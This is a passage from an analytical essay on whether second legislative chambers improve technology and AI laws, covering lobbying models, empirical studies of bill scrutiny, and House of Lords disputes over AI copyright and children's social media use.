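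Suppose that on the line from 0 to 100 the median voter is at 50, the current law is at 80, and an advocate wants the strictest law possible, at 0. A single chamber with its median at 50 would accept anything closer to 50 than the current law, so the advocate can propose 21 and win. If there are two chambers, with medians at 40 and 60, the chamber at 60 would reject anything below 40, so the advocate has to propose about 41. If the current law is at 58 instead, the single chamber would accept 43, while the two chambers would leave the law at 58. Compared with a single chamber, two chambers leave the law 20 points closer to the median voter in the first case and 1 point farther away in the second.

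The result depends on whether the advocate can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If members of a single chamber could amend the bill, they could move it to 50. The result also depends on how often laws fall inside the gridlock interval, and drift may repeatedly put technology laws there.

### Letting ministers change the rules

Legislators can avoid some of the delay by including a power to update the rules in the original Act. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can change that number without a new law, through a "delegated act", but the European Parliament or the member governments can object within a fixed period.

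In the example above, a minister with this power could return the law from 58 to 45 without asking the second chamber. Members of that chamber might still agree to the power in advance, because drift can also go against them. If computation gets cheaper, ordinary firms may cross the threshold, and a law meant for a few large developers becomes stricter without amendment.

Letting ministers change the law reduces Parliament's control over it. A minister who can move the law back to 45 can also move it to 40, and the second chamber can't reverse this alone, because taking the power back requires a new Act that the first chamber must also pass. In Britain, members of both houses can usually approve or reject ministers' rules but not amend them, and the Commons rejected none between 1979 and 2024. Legislators can keep some control by letting ministers change a number but not the purpose of the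 law, or by setting a date when the power ends. But a narrow power won't help if the technology changes in a way the drafters didn't foresee, and both chambers must agree to renew a power that ends after five years.

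## The case that a second chamber helps lobbies block

Second chambers are said to help incumbents, the companies already established in a market, because a bill needs the consent of both chambers to become law, while its opponents only need to win in one. A company that does well under existing law also gains from every month a bill spends in the second chamber, and gains most if the bill never passes.

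Suppose a lobby must spend 10 to get its way in the first chamber and 6 in the second, whether it wants a bill to pass or fail. It might spend this on staff time, campaign donations or briefing papers, not only bribes. In a legislature with only the first chamber, the lobby spends 10 to pass or stop a bill. With both chambers, it spends 16 to pass a bill, because both must approve it, but only 6 to stop one, because it can block the bill in the cheaper chamber.

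Now suppose an AI developer expects a bill on safety tests to cost it 8. It wouldn't pay 10 to stop the bill in a single chamber, but it would pay 6 to stop it in the second of two. Another company wants a law that makes every chatbot use its age-checking software. The law would be worth 12 to the company, so it would pay 10 to get it through a single chamber, but not 16 to get it through two. The second chamber therefore prevents the favour to the software company, but the public also loses the safety tests.

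A lobby can stop a bill by winning over either chamber, so a second chamber makes blocking cheaper whenever its members are easier to win over than those of the first. If both chambers cost the same, the lobby pays the same with or without the second. An extra chamber can make blocking more expensive only by changing how members of the first behave. Suppose each chamber's price is equally likely to be 6 or 10, independently of the other's. A lobby facing one chamber pays 8 on average to stop a bill. A lobby that can choose between two pays 10 only when both are expensive, which happens a quarter of the time, so it pays 7 on average.

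Lobbying money buys less where the second chamber can only delay a law. Against a determined government, a win in the House of Lords delays a rule by about a year. If the rule would cost a company 2 units a year, it makes no sense to spend 6 on that delay. Spending the same amount on a permanent block in the US Senate would pay for itself in three years.

### Which side existing law favours

Incumbents benefit from easy blocking only when they like the current law. An AI developer usually likes it in a country with no rules on AI. But if copyright law already requires a licence to copy books for training, the developer needs a new exception, and authors can win by blocking it. Similarly, if several American states have passed AI laws, a company that wants a federal law to override them (known as preemption) needs both houses of Congress to pass it.

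Some incumbents want new rules because their smaller rivals can't afford to comply. An expensive licensing scheme for AI models could suit a company that already employs two hundred compliance staff. A second chamber makes such a scheme harder to pass.

### Special favours in new laws

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock used this second effect to defend having two chambers in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Their chapter *The Bicameral Legislature* starts with nine voters from three interests, Labor, Property and Trade. Each interest elects one member of the lower house. Each of the three upper-house members represents a mixture of all three interests. Labor and Property can easily combine in the lower house to pass a bill at Trade's expense. The bill gets through the upper house only if two members there also owe their seats to Labor and Property voters. Otherwise it needs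 the vote of a member who depends on a Trade voter, and its supporters have to offer Trade something as well.

They then worked out how many voters a special interest needs, using an example of 39,601 voters in a square of 199 rows and 199 columns. Each column elects a member of the lower house and each row a member of the upper. A group that cares intensely about a subsidy can trade its votes on other issues to get it. With only a lower house, it needs 100 voters in each of 100 columns, or 10,000 in all, about a quarter of the electorate. With an upper house, it also needs 100 voters in each of 100 rows. If the two sets of supporters overlap only by chance, about 2,500 people belong to both, so the group needs about 17,500 voters, or 44 percent. A single house would need a seven-eighths majority rule to require that many.

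Bills that people care about equally strongly, such as changes to the criminal code, pass two chambers almost as easily as one, because a national majority on such a bill is usually also a majority in most of each chamber's districts. This is the strongest part of the argument, because a seven-eighths rule in a single house would obstruct these bills too.

The protection depends on the two houses' districts cutting across each other, and Buchanan and Tullock admitted that no country's districts fully do. They saw little reason for a second house that represents the same voters as the first, except perhaps more careful consideration. They also thought American farmers had nearly a ready-made coalition in both houses of Congress. *Towards a theory of bicameralism* (Grofman, Brunell and Feld, 2012) adds that trading votes between the chambers can help a minority control policy.

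Their arithmetic applies only to passing a bill. To block one, a group needs 100 of the 199 members in either house, so 10,000 voters are enough whether there is one house or two. With two, it can choose the house where its supporters are better placed. A second chamber therefore makes it harder for a chipmaker to win a subsidy, but not for a developer to block a bill requiring safety tests.

### Why a chamber might raise its own price

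So far the price of buying each chamber's votes has been fixed. Diermeier and Myerson (1999), in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, argued that legislators choose it through the rules they make for themselves. In their model, two lobbies compete to buy votes. As Le Breton and Zaporozhets (2008) explain in *Sequential Legislative Lobbying under Political Certainty*, the lobby that wants a new law makes its offers to legislators first, and the lobby that prefers existing law sees them and then replies. In Diermeier and Myerson's version, legislators don't care about the policy and vote for whoever pays them more.

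Because the defenders move last, they can buy the cheapest group of legislators large enough to block a bill. Suppose a chamber has three members, a bill needs two votes, so any two members can block it, and the defenders would spend up to 12 to stop it. The reformers have to offer each member at least 6, or 18 in total, because otherwise the defenders could buy some pair for less than 12. The reformers therefore go ahead only if the new law is worth at least one and a half times as much to them as existing law is to the defenders. Diermeier and Myerson call this ratio the hurdle factor.

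The hurdle factor is close to 2 in a large chamber that decides by simple majority. If a chamber of 100 requires 60 votes, any 41 members can block, and the factor rises to 100/41, about 2.4. If one leader decides for everybody, the factor is 1. Testa's handbook chapter explains that the factors of two chambers add up because the lobby that wants a bill passed has to pay each chamber enough to stop it from blocking.

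Legislators in this model prefer the rules that bring them the most in payments. Suppose the defenders' stake is 1 and the reformers' stake varies, with a 1/*x*² chance of reaching *x*. A single chamber with a hurdle factor of 1 collects 1 on every bill. With a factor of 2, it would collect 2 on the quarter of bills where the reformers went ahead, an average of 0.5 per bill. The lower factor brings in more, so the chamber's members have a reason to hand power to a leader.

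The result changes if there is another chamber with a factor of 2. A chamber with a factor of 1 then brings the total price to 3 and collects 1 on a ninth of bills, an average of 0.11 per bill. If it raises its factor to 2, the total becomes 4 and it collects 2 on a sixteenth of bills, an average of 0.125. It gains because doubling its factor raises the total by only a third, and the other chamber bears part of the loss when reformers give up.

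Diermeier and Myerson conclude that a second chamber, or a president with a veto, can encourage a chamber to adopt supermajority rules or give some of its members a veto. If they are right, adding a second chamber can create more than one veto point, because each house also becomes harder to get through. The US Senate's 60-vote rule fits this argument, but the Senate's history fits less well. In 1806 senators dropped the motion that would have let a simple majority end debate, decades before anyone exploited its absence.

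Nebraska's single house also requires a supermajority, 33 of its 49 members, to end a filibuster. The theory can account for this apparent counterexample because Nebraska's governor has a veto, which, in the theory, works much like another chamber. Because the theory fits both cases, it is hard to test with either.

This argument depends heavily on two assumptions. It assumes that legislators have no views on policy, though they usually do, and that defenders make the last offer, which accounts for part of their advantage. Le Breton and Zaporozhets describe a rival model by Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky in which lobbies can keep raising their bids, so the result depends on the lobbies' budgets and the legislators' own preferences. A lobby fighting an AI bill gets to read it first, but the bill's supporters can usually respond.

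### Party control and corruption

Cecilia Testa's *Government Corruption and Legislative Procedures* (2003) models a different contest, between a lobby and the voters. Legislators choose between a cheap and an expensive version of a public project, such as a road. A firm profits only from the expensive version. Voters throw out legislators who choose it, so the firm has to compensate those legislators for losing office.

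Suppose a legislator who gives in pays 2 as a share of the project's cost, and the other party then chooses the next project. The legislator loses a further 5 from that change of power if the parties are far apart and 1 if they are close. If one party controls both chambers, the firm has to cover these losses twice. If a different party controls each chamber, the legislator from the other party gains from the change of power, which cancels the first legislator's loss from it, so the firm only has to cover the two shares of the project's cost.

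| Who controls the legislature | Firm's price, parties far apart | Firm's price, parties close |
|---|---|---|
| One chamber | 7 | 3 |
| Two chambers, same party | 14 | 6 |
| Two chambers, different parties | 4 | 4 |

Testa found that a second chamber protects voters when one party controls both chambers, but makes lobbying easier for firms when control is split and the parties are far apart. She also found that a second chamber that can amend bills protects voters better than one that can only accept or reject them.

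These are the prices of getting a new law passed. When the lobby wants to keep existing law, voters in Testa's model need both chambers to change it, while the lobby needs only one to block the change, as in the price example. Her two chambers are equally expensive, so adding the second does not change the price of blocking.

Testa compared corruption in 43 democracies using an index for the 1980s. In a simple comparison, countries with one chamber had almost the same level of corruption as countries with two. Once she accounted for party control, having two chambers was associated with less corruption where legislators were likely to belong to the same party, and with more where they were likely to belong to different parties that were far apart politically. This pattern became much less statistically significant when she controlled for colonial history. In *Bicameralism and corruption*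 (Testa, 2010), she reported strong support for the theory from 35 democracies between 1996 and 2004.

Corruption indices are a poor measure of legal lobbying, because a company can defeat an AI bill without bribing anyone. The theory also applies only where voters can punish members of both chambers. British voters can't punish members of the House of Lords, and Testa counted Britain as having one chamber in her 2003 study. Of the four chambers compared here, the US Senate fits her model best.

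Testa finds that voters do best if one party controls both chambers, which complicates the usual advice that the chambers should differ. Her result is still compatible with Buchanan and Tullock's view that the chambers should represent different groupings of voters, because members of one party can sit for different kinds of district.

### Lobbying against a deadline

Facchini and Testa (2016), in *Corruption and Bicameral Reforms*, modeled lobbying when legislators are short of time. They found that a lobby can then win over two chambers more cheaply than one, even when the members of both want the same things. A legislator in a single chamber can refuse a lobby's offer and still pass the bill. With two chambers, a refusal may leave too little time for both to act, so legislators who want some law on their record will accept a smaller offer.

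Suppose a legislator would normally want 16 to give a firm what it asks for, and passing a bill is worth 8 to that legislator in this term and 8 in the next. Now add a second chamber that can only accept or reject the bill and charges 3. With plenty of time, the firm pays 19 in total. But if refusing the firm means an even chance of no law in each term, the legislator expects to lose 4 per term, or 8 in all, by refusing, and so accepts 8 instead of 16. The firm then pays 11 for both chambers, compared with 16 if there were only one.

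This is most likely with bills that legislators feel they must pass, such as annual budgets. Facchini and Testa cite news reports that New York's governor might have had to accept hundreds of millions of dollars of extra spending to pass the 2005 budget on time. A company could try to attach an exemption from AI rules to such a bill. A related concern, from Brown and Garlick's work on American states, is that legislators who are short of time rely more on lobbyists.

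When Nebraska gave up its second chamber, opponents feared a "lobbyist's paradise". Facchini and Testa report that historical studies found the fear unfounded, and that Nebraska is among the least corrupt states in more recent data. Nebraska may have been unusually honest before the change, so this is weak evidence that single chambers resist lobbies better, though it is decent evidence that they needn't be much worse.

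### How often lobbies defend existing law

The blocking argument matters more if lobbies spend much of their effort trying to prevent policy change. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors followed 98 issues in Washington, which they chose by asking a random sample of lobbyists what they were working on. After four years, policy had not changed on about six in ten of these issues. Money alone was a poor predictor of who won, partly because rich and poor groups often worked on the same side.

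Amy McKay's *Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes* (2012) estimated that in Washington it takes about three and a half lobbyists working for a proposal to offset one working against it. That ratio is larger than the hurdle factor of nearly 2 for a large single chamber and close to the factor of about 4 for two such chambers. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since the number of lobbyists doesn't measure how much they spend.

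Neither study can show how much of the defenders' advantage comes from the second chamber, because both covered only the United States. Even with one house, Congress would leave most issues alone in any given year, because officials have limited time and many proposals never attract enough attention to need blocking.

### Losing twice, and who else can block

A second chamber can also undo a lobby's win in the first. Suppose a company pays 10 in the first chamber to weaken a safety bill. With only one chamber, it would need to spend nothing more, but members of a second chamber can restore the original duty, and the company may have to spend another 6 to keep the bill weak. A second chamber therefore helps a company most clearly when it wants no law at all. If it expects some law to pass and wants that law to be weak, it may have to defend its changes in both chambers.

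Groups other than companies also block bills. *IG Influence on Policy Proposals and Passage* quotes a lobbyist who described the job as "blocking bad bills and supporting bills that expand civil liberties". Consumer groups and musicians lobby peers too, and an appointed chamber may be more open to people who bring arguments but no donations. If a creators' group has 7 to spend, it can't stop a new copyright exception in a single chamber where blocking costs 10, but it can in a second chamber where blocking costs 6.

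That helps groups defending a right they already have. The same creators would need 16 to win a new rule requiring AI companies to disclose what they trained on.

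## Do second chambers examine the bills they receive?

The arguments so far all depend on what members of a second chamber do with a bill. In the fault-finding example, the case for a second chamber depended on the share of missed faults that it caught. Nobody has measured that share, because nobody has a complete list of the faults in a bill. Political scientists have instead measured things that should accompany careful examination, such as how often members change bills, how long they spend on them and how many they stop. Most of this research covers all kinds of legislation, and technology bills are a small part of it.

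### Changes to twelve British bills

*Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, by Russell, Gover and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers followed 12 government bills through both houses of the British Parliament, seven from the Labour government of 2005–2010 and five from the first two years of the coalition that replaced it. They recorded who proposed each of the 4,361 amendments, what it would have done and what happened to it. They also interviewed more than 120 people, including ministers, civil servants and lobbyists.

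| Stage | Amendments proposed | Amendments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Main stages in the Commons | 1,779 | 304 |
| Main stages in the Lords | 2,384 | 498 |
| Exchanges between the two houses | 198 | 162 |
| Total | 4,361 | 964 |

Just over half of the agreed amendments came in the main stages in the Lords. That overstates what a second chamber adds, because the Lords was the first chamber to see some of the 12 bills. One policy change can also require many amendments to make the rest of the bill consistent with it.

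Ministers proposed 886 amendments, of which 839 passed. Everyone else proposed 3,475, of which 125 passed, 121 of them in the Lords. Parliament later overturned 99 of the 125, leaving 26, or about 0.7 percent of those proposed. (The paper mistakenly gives the rate as below 0.01 percent.) On these figures, peers examined the bills at length but changed very little.

But a simple count of successful amendments doesn't show how members usually get their way. Suppose a peer proposes in committee that a regulator must publish its test methods, then withdraws the amendment when the minister promises to think about it. A few weeks later the minister proposes something similar, which passes without a vote. The count would record a success for the minister and a failure for the peer.

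Russell and colleagues therefore linked amendments with similar effects into strands, the longest of which ran through 13 stages. This turned the 4,361 amendments into 2,050 strands. In 300 of them, at least one amendment passed and survived. Another 176 contributed to a change, usually because ministers met several similar demands with one amendment. The remaining 1,574 had no effect on policy.

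Ministers insist on their own wording because they want to deny the opposition a visible victory, need time to consult other departments, and want the drafting to be correct. So when a peer spots a fault, the government's lawyers usually write the correction, which probably improves the bill's technical quality.

About 69 percent of the government's amendments had little policy substance. They clarified a clause, corrected a technical point or followed from a change elsewhere in the bill. Of the rest, 60 percent followed pressure from members outside the government. Fewer than one in five government amendments were therefore policy changes that other members had asked for.

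The 69 percent may be the more relevant group for judging technical quality, since it would include clearer definitions, but it would also include renumbered cross-references. The government's own lawyers probably found many of the mistakes and corrected them at the next available stage. A single-chamber legislature could provide such a stage by adding another reading.

### Do peers raise different points?

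Rogers's argument for two similar chambers depends on members of the second noticing things that members of the first did not. The Westminster figures allow a rough check. Members outside the government started 1,864 strands and pursued 385 of them in both houses. Russell and colleagues report cross-party support for 12 percent of strands confined to the Commons, 25 percent of those confined to the Lords, 50 percent of those in both, and about 26 percent overall. Together, these figures imply that roughly 850 strands came up only in the Lords and roughly 630 only in the Commons.

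Peers therefore raised many points that MPs did not, which is the best evidence in this research that a second chamber does its own examination of a bill. It is much less clear how many of those points identified faults. Opposition members told the researchers that they often propose amendments just to make a minister explain a clause. They also use amendments to advertise their own policies, to embarrass the government, or to fill time so that an important vote happens when their colleagues are in the building. One said that such amendments could "make the bill make no sense".

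Peers also have more opportunity to press a point. In the Commons, the chair can decline to select an amendment, and some selected amendments never come to a decision. Of the 1,889 amendments that MPs and ministers proposed there, 1,003 were not selected or never came to a decision, although members debated some of them. The Lords has no such selection. Rodgers reported in *Ping Pong*, an article for *The House* magazine, that many peers believe the heavy work of scrutiny increasingly falls to them.

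Opposition frontbenchers started 139 strands that led to some change in the law. The Lords was involved in 105 of these, and only 20 succeeded entirely within the Commons without help from the government's own MPs. Some of the 20 were the kind of correction that defenders of second chambers have in mind. For instance, a Commons committee found that the Identity Cards Bill did not explicitly make manufacturing false cards an offence, and MPs got the bill changed to say so.

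Peers often contributed by putting pressure on the government. Two Labour MPs who chaired Commons committees first proposed extending the new crime of corporate manslaughter to deaths in custody. Opposition peers and a crossbencher, David Ramsbotham, then pursued the proposal in the Lords until the government gave way. The MPs couldn't outvote their own government, but no party had a majority in the Lords, so ministers had to take the same argument more seriously there.

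Strands with cross-party support contributed to a change more often than those without it. The figures were 20 and 7 percent in 2005–2010, and 33 and 20 percent in 2010–2012. The support may not have caused the difference, because better amendments presumably attract more signatures.

The Public Bodies Bill, which would have let ministers abolish or merge government bodies, also raised the later figures considerably. The government deleted a list of 150 bodies from the bill after protests in the Lords, which settled 70 strands. Without those strands, the success rate for members outside the government in 2010–2012 falls from 23 percent to about 16 percent, still above the 10 percent of the Labour years. The bill started in the Lords, so peers won this concession as members of the first chamber.

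A second chamber can influence a bill without amending it. Since the late 1990s, British departments have had to write a plan for getting each bill through Parliament, and a cabinet committee must approve it before a minister introduces the bill. At first these plans dealt only with the Lords. In a summary of their book *Legislation at Westminster* (2017), Russell and Gover argue that governments often change a bill because they expect trouble, or stop considering ideas that Parliament would refuse. But a minister may drop a sound clause as easily as a faulty one to avoid a dispute, so this influence is no more reliable a sign of better laws than amendments are.

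### Defeats in the Lords

Newspapers usually judge the Lords by government defeats, the votes a government loses. UK Parliament's *Government defeats in the House of Lords* (2024) lists them by session from 1975–76. The Labour governments of the 1970s lost as many as 126 votes in a session, while the Conservative governments of 1979–1997 never lost more than 22. Most hereditary peers were Conservatives, which explains the gap more simply than the possibility that Conservative bills were better.

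Most hereditary peers left in 1999, and no party has had a majority since. Conservative governments now often lose votes too. Peers defeated them a record 128 times in 2021–22 and 125 times in the next session.

Labour's large majority in the Commons after the 2024 election did not protect it from defeats in the Lords either. Peers had defeated the government 111 times by January 2026, according to Elgot's *Guardian* report *Lords at war*. But that was a year and a half into an unusually long session. The session with the most defeats had lasted less than a year, so peers were defeating Labour at only a little over half the monthly rate. They were still doing so on 27 April 2026, two days before the session closed, when they voted by 316 to 165 to insist on their changes to a schools bill, according to UK Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026). Conservatives cast 184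 of the 316 votes.

Elgot also describes a Labour adviser who sat opposite two Conservative peers in the Lords canteen soon after the election. According to the adviser, the pair agreed to undermine and slow down all the government's legislation because they were angry about the plan to remove hereditary peers. The story comes from a political opponent, but it illustrates why counts of amendments and votes are hard to interpret. Peers propose amendments and call votes both to delay a bill and to fix flaws in it.

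Government defeats in the Lords don't show how much peers influenced the law. Peers made four amendments to the bill removing the hereditary peers, and MPs rejected all four on 4 September 2025, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill* (2025). Russell's earlier statistical work found that governments gave way more readily when some of their own supporters had rebelled. Peers can also change a bill without defeating the government. In 1998–99 they made 793 amendments in committees of the whole house, and UK Parliament counts only five defeats at that stage.

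The number of amendments that peers propose is an even weaker guide to the value of their work, because one good amendment to an important definition could matter more than many others. England compared the ten bills with the most amendments in Lords committees up to November 2025. The assisted dying bill had 1,071 amendments to its 51 pages, or 21 per page. A bill to regulate football clubs had 3.2 per page. The Data (Use and Access) Bill had about one per page, the lowest rate of the ten, even though a few of its amendments, on AI and copyright, caused one of the session's fiercest disputes.

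The political scientist André Bächtiger and his colleagues measure the quality of parliamentary debate by coding speeches for, among other things, how well speakers justify their demands and how much respect they show opponents. In a 2005 review of the evidence, they concluded that second chambers, closed meetings and issues that divide the parties less all encourage respectful exchanges. Members who debate respectfully don't necessarily find mistakes in a bill, though a minister may find it easier to admit one to a respectful opponent.

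In the Lords, Russell and Gover credit much of this to the crossbenchers, whom ministers have to persuade with evidence. Crossbenchers can also bring expert knowledge, as when Baroness Finlay, a doctor, led successful resistance to a plan to abolish the post of Chief Coroner. The Lords has plenty of doctors and lawyers but probably far fewer people who have built an AI system, so this advantage may be smaller for AI bills.

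### Time to read in the American states

In the American states, Brown and Garlick compared many pairs of chambers with nearly equal powers. They used the records of 186,453 bills from 2009 to 2018 to calculate, for each state and two-year period, the percentage of bills passed by one chamber that the other also passed. This concurrence rate averaged 73.4 percent.

Going from a fairly short session to a fairly long one (from one standard deviation below the average to one above) lowered the rate by about 11 percentage points. Brown and Garlick detected no separate effect from staff budgets or members' salaries. This is a little surprising, because a researcher who can read a technical bill would seem at least as useful as another month of sittings. But longer sessions, bigger staff budgets and higher salaries usually go together, so their effects are hard to separate with 44 states.

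Party differences mattered less than veto player theory predicts. The concurrence rate was about 5 or 6 percentage points lower when different parties controlled the two chambers, and in one version of the analysis this difference could not be distinguished from chance. Ezrow and colleagues had a similar difficulty with seat shares in national parliaments. If Brown and Garlick are right, a second chamber needs time to examine bills at least as much as it needs a different party in charge.

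A second chamber that is short of time can give bills very little debate. In Utah, the typical successful bill got only about two minutes of debate in its second chamber. It waited 15 days for its first floor vote, then only 10 more for a vote in the other chamber. Senate rules require two votes on each bill, at least a day apart, but senators can suspend this requirement. They held only one vote on 58 percent of successful House bills, compared with 33 percent of successful Senate bills.

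A shorter second reading can still be careful, since the first chamber may already have dealt with the obvious problems. But a bill that defines "automated decision system" would be hard to check in two minutes, so the rest of the checking would have to happen in committee.

A low concurrence rate doesn't prove that members read the bills, either. In 2018, horse racing briefly became illegal in Massachusetts because the state Senate had not approved a bill that the House had passed six days earlier. The Senate president was holding it back to punish the House speaker, who had ignored one of the Senate's priorities and whose district had the largest racing venue. A bill that dies this way counts in the data the same as one that senators studied and found defective.

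The measure also leaves out amendments, which Brown and Garlick chose not to count because some are friendly corrections and others are meant to kill the bill. But they cite a 2022 study by Todd Makse that supports their account. It found that second chambers amended more bills in better-resourced legislatures.

The pattern comes almost entirely from differences between states, since few states changed much in ten years, and those with long sessions may differ in other ways. California's legislature is among the best resourced in the country, but its chambers pass an unusually high share of each other's bills. Many of the largest AI developers are based in California, so a general finding about American states could be a poor guide to the state that matters most for AI.

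### Bills that die in Italy

A bill in Italy can start in either house of parliament. In *‘Useless Approvals’. Italian Bicameralism and its Decisional Capacity*, the political scientists Andrea Pedrazzani and Francesco Zucchini studied 5,649 bills that had passed at least one house between 1979 and 2018. About 20 percent never became law. They call these cases useless approvals because the first house spent time on a bill that was not enacted.

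In Italy, about 28 percent of the bills that became law needed more than the minimum of two readings, one in each house. An extra reading is normally necessary only if the second house changes the text, so that house left roughly seven laws in ten unchanged. It may have examined them closely and found nothing wrong, or it may have had little time to amend them, because Italian governments make heavy use of emergency decrees, which lapse unless both houses approve them within 60 days.

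Pedrazzani and Zucchini found that bills in Italy were more likely to die when the parties' shares of seats differed more between the houses. The effect was stronger for bills from ordinary members than for government bills. That makes the American result harder to explain, since members formally sponsor all bills in American states too. Pedrazzani and Zucchini may have measured disagreement better, because Italy had many parties whose strength varied between the houses.

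Many bills failed for reasons that had little to do with disagreement between the houses. Bills were more likely to fail if members introduced them late in a parliament, or if the government changed before the houses had finished with them. Members of the first house may also pass a bill that they expect the other to block, because their voters will give them credit for trying. Norris complained of this habit in American states.

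Bills that needed advice from more committees were more likely to die, apparently because members of one house found it harder to predict how the other would react. But bills on space, science, technology and communications were among the least likely to die. After allowing for other factors, their odds of dying were about 94 percent lower than those of farming bills. An AI bill would be highly technical, but it might also need advice from the committees on health, employment and justice. Technology bills in this period more often dealt with narrower matters such as telecommunications, so the 94 percent figure probably overstates a broad AI bill's chances.

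The label "useless" also fits only if the bill deserved to pass. If the second house stopped a harmful bill, stopping it was useful, though the first house may have been wrong to approve it. Brown and Garlick make the same point about their own results, that different outcomes under two chambers are not necessarily better ones. Finding out whether they are better would mean following the laws after they took effect.

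### What happened to identity cards

The 12 British bills include both the bill that created one technology law and the bill that repealed it. In 2005, the Labour government introduced the Identity Cards Bill, which provided for cards backed by a national register of personal and biometric data. Conservative and Liberal Democrat peers opposed making the scheme compulsory. Some Labour MPs were also uneasy, partly because their manifesto had promised a voluntary scheme, and the government gave way. Russell and Gover say that amendments from this dispute contributed to the scheme's collapse.

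The Identity Documents Bill, which is also among the 12, abolished the cards in 2010, less than five years after the original bill became law. Judged by how long it lasted, the original law did badly, although peers had examined and changed it. Opponents of identity cards would say that the peers had improved it, because hardly anyone had to carry a card. Neither view depends on how well the law was worded. The two parties that had opposed the original bill in the Lords formed the government in 2010. They would probably have abolished a compulsory scheme too, though this would have been harder if millions of people had already had cards.

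## What the House of Lords changed in three technology bills

The government proposed identity cards, and peers tried to limit them. In three later disputes, over AI training, social media and chatbots, peers wanted rules that ministers had left out, and they added them to government bills on other subjects. Ministers opposed the additions each time. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits as a crossbencher and campaigns for children's safety online, led two of the disputes and was active in the third.

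Writing a new rule is harder than checking someone else's, and peers had to do it without the government's lawyers. The study of twelve earlier bills found that those lawyers usually write the wording that becomes law.

### Copyright and AI training

The government introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill in the Lords in October 2024. It dealt with digital identity checks, the sharing of customer data and the data protection regulator, but did not address AI companies copying books and songs. Ministers opened a separate consultation on that question in December. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2025) lists its four options: leave copyright law alone, require a licence in all cases, create a broad exception for data mining, or create an exception that lets copyright owners opt out. Ministers preferred the opt-out.

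In January 2025 peers voted by 145 to 126 for clauses from Kidron that would have required developers to follow British copyright law wherever they trained their models. Developers would also have had to disclose what text and data they used and which web crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) had gathered it. Disclosure mattered most, because an author who can't find out whether a company copied a book can't sue the company or sell it a licence.

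MPs removed the clauses. On 12 May peers voted by 272 to 125 to put a disclosure duty back, and two days later MPs rejected it by 297 to 168. The only formal reason MPs gave was financial privilege, which spared ministers from giving a formal answer on copyright. Kidron therefore offered a reworded duty instead of insisting on the original, and peers backed it by 287 to 118. MPs rejected the new version by 195 to 124, and peers defeated the government twice more in early June.

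Peers were in about as strong a position as they ever are. The bill had started in the Lords, so the Parliament Acts did not apply, and in a deadlock the government would have lost the whole bill, including the identity checks. An earlier version had already collapsed at the change of government in 2024. But peers weren't willing to let the bill fall, and on 11 June they accepted the government's text and gave up the disclosure duty. Probably few of them wanted to be blamed for losing a whole data bill over one subject on which MPs had repeatedly voted against them.

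Instead, ministers had to publish an economic assessment of the four options and a report on how developers use copyright works. The report had to include proposals on web crawlers, disclosure, licensing and enforcement, and to cover AI systems developed abroad. Ministers had first offered to do this within a year, but the final deadline was nine months, with a progress statement after six. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, also announced a cross-party working group, but the chairs of the committees he hoped to involve called it confusing and duplicative.

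The bill became law on 19 June 2025, so the nine-month deadline fell on 18 March 2026, and the UK government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that day. The consultation behind it had drawn 11,520 responses (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*). The lawyer Fairhurst (2026) wrote in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* that the government had "essentially binned all of its options" and would wait to see what happened in the courts, the economy and other countries. The courts had not helped much so far. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many of the most interesting claims in Getty Images' case against the AI company Stability AI dropped out at trial.

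So the Act doesn't require developers to disclose anything. But ministers also dropped the exception that would have weakened authors' and musicians' existing rights. This is the pattern to expect if blocking a change is easier than winning a new rule. The Lords can't take all the credit, since neither house voted on the exception and the consultation responses may have been enough to make ministers drop it. But after five weeks of defeats, ministers could hardly have expected peers to pass a bill containing the exception easily.

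It is harder to say whether Kidron's duty would have made good law. Much of the detail would have been left to later regulations, and it was unclear how a British regulator would check what a company had copied on servers abroad.

### Social media and under-16s

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill covered schools and children's social care. On 21 January 2026 peers added a clause, proposed by John Nash, a Conservative former minister, to keep under-16s off social media, much as Australia does. MPs rejected it by 307 to 173.

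Ministers wanted an enabling power instead, to use after a consultation they launched on 2 March. They offered to report to Parliament within six months if they had not acted by then. Peers refused, but Nash softened his clause so that ministers could either keep under-16s off "user-to-user" services, where people see what others post, or restrict particular features. MPs rejected this version too, by 260 to 161 on 22 April. Valerie Vaz MP notes on her website that one of its three amendments engaged financial privilege.

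When the bill came back for a third round on 27 April, the session had two days left. The website Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces the debate. Jacqui Smith, the minister, announced that the Secretary of State "must" act after the consultation, where the earlier text had said "may". The change was smaller than it sounds because the duty was to make "such provision as the Secretary of State considers appropriate", so a minister who thought a bedtime curfew was enough could have stopped there. Nash said it was not a "must" to do anything very specific.

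The timetable was also generous. Ministers would have had six months to make a progress statement, another 18 to lay the first regulations before Parliament, and 12 more if they missed that date. That makes 36 months, although Smith asked peers to think of it as 24 at most. Diana Barran, for the Conservatives, said three years could mean never, because a general election might come first.

Smith defended the vague wording by arguing that ministers couldn't write the age of 16 into the bill before the consultation ended. More than 55,000 people had already responded, and some restrictions might suit older teenagers as well. Nash said ministers in the Commons were also defending the long timetable by citing the risk of a court challenge. He argued that vagueness was the bigger legal risk, since anyone can challenge a minister's use of a broad discretion, while judges can't strike down something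 that an Act plainly requires. Nash had the stronger argument on legal certainty, because a company can't prepare for a rule when it knows neither the age limit nor the features covered. Smith's version would be easier to adjust if the evidence changed, which matters more in this field than in most.

Tim Clement-Jones, for the Liberal Democrats, said that the near-blanket ban in Nash's clause might block Wikipedia by accident and would leave children facing an unfiltered internet on their sixteenth birthday. He preferred Kidron's rival version, which would have banned design features such as infinite scrolling, made senior executives liable and let children get court orders against companies. Smith objected that its many conditions and heavy penalties would in effect take children off the internet altogether, and that court action would help only the few families able to pay for it.

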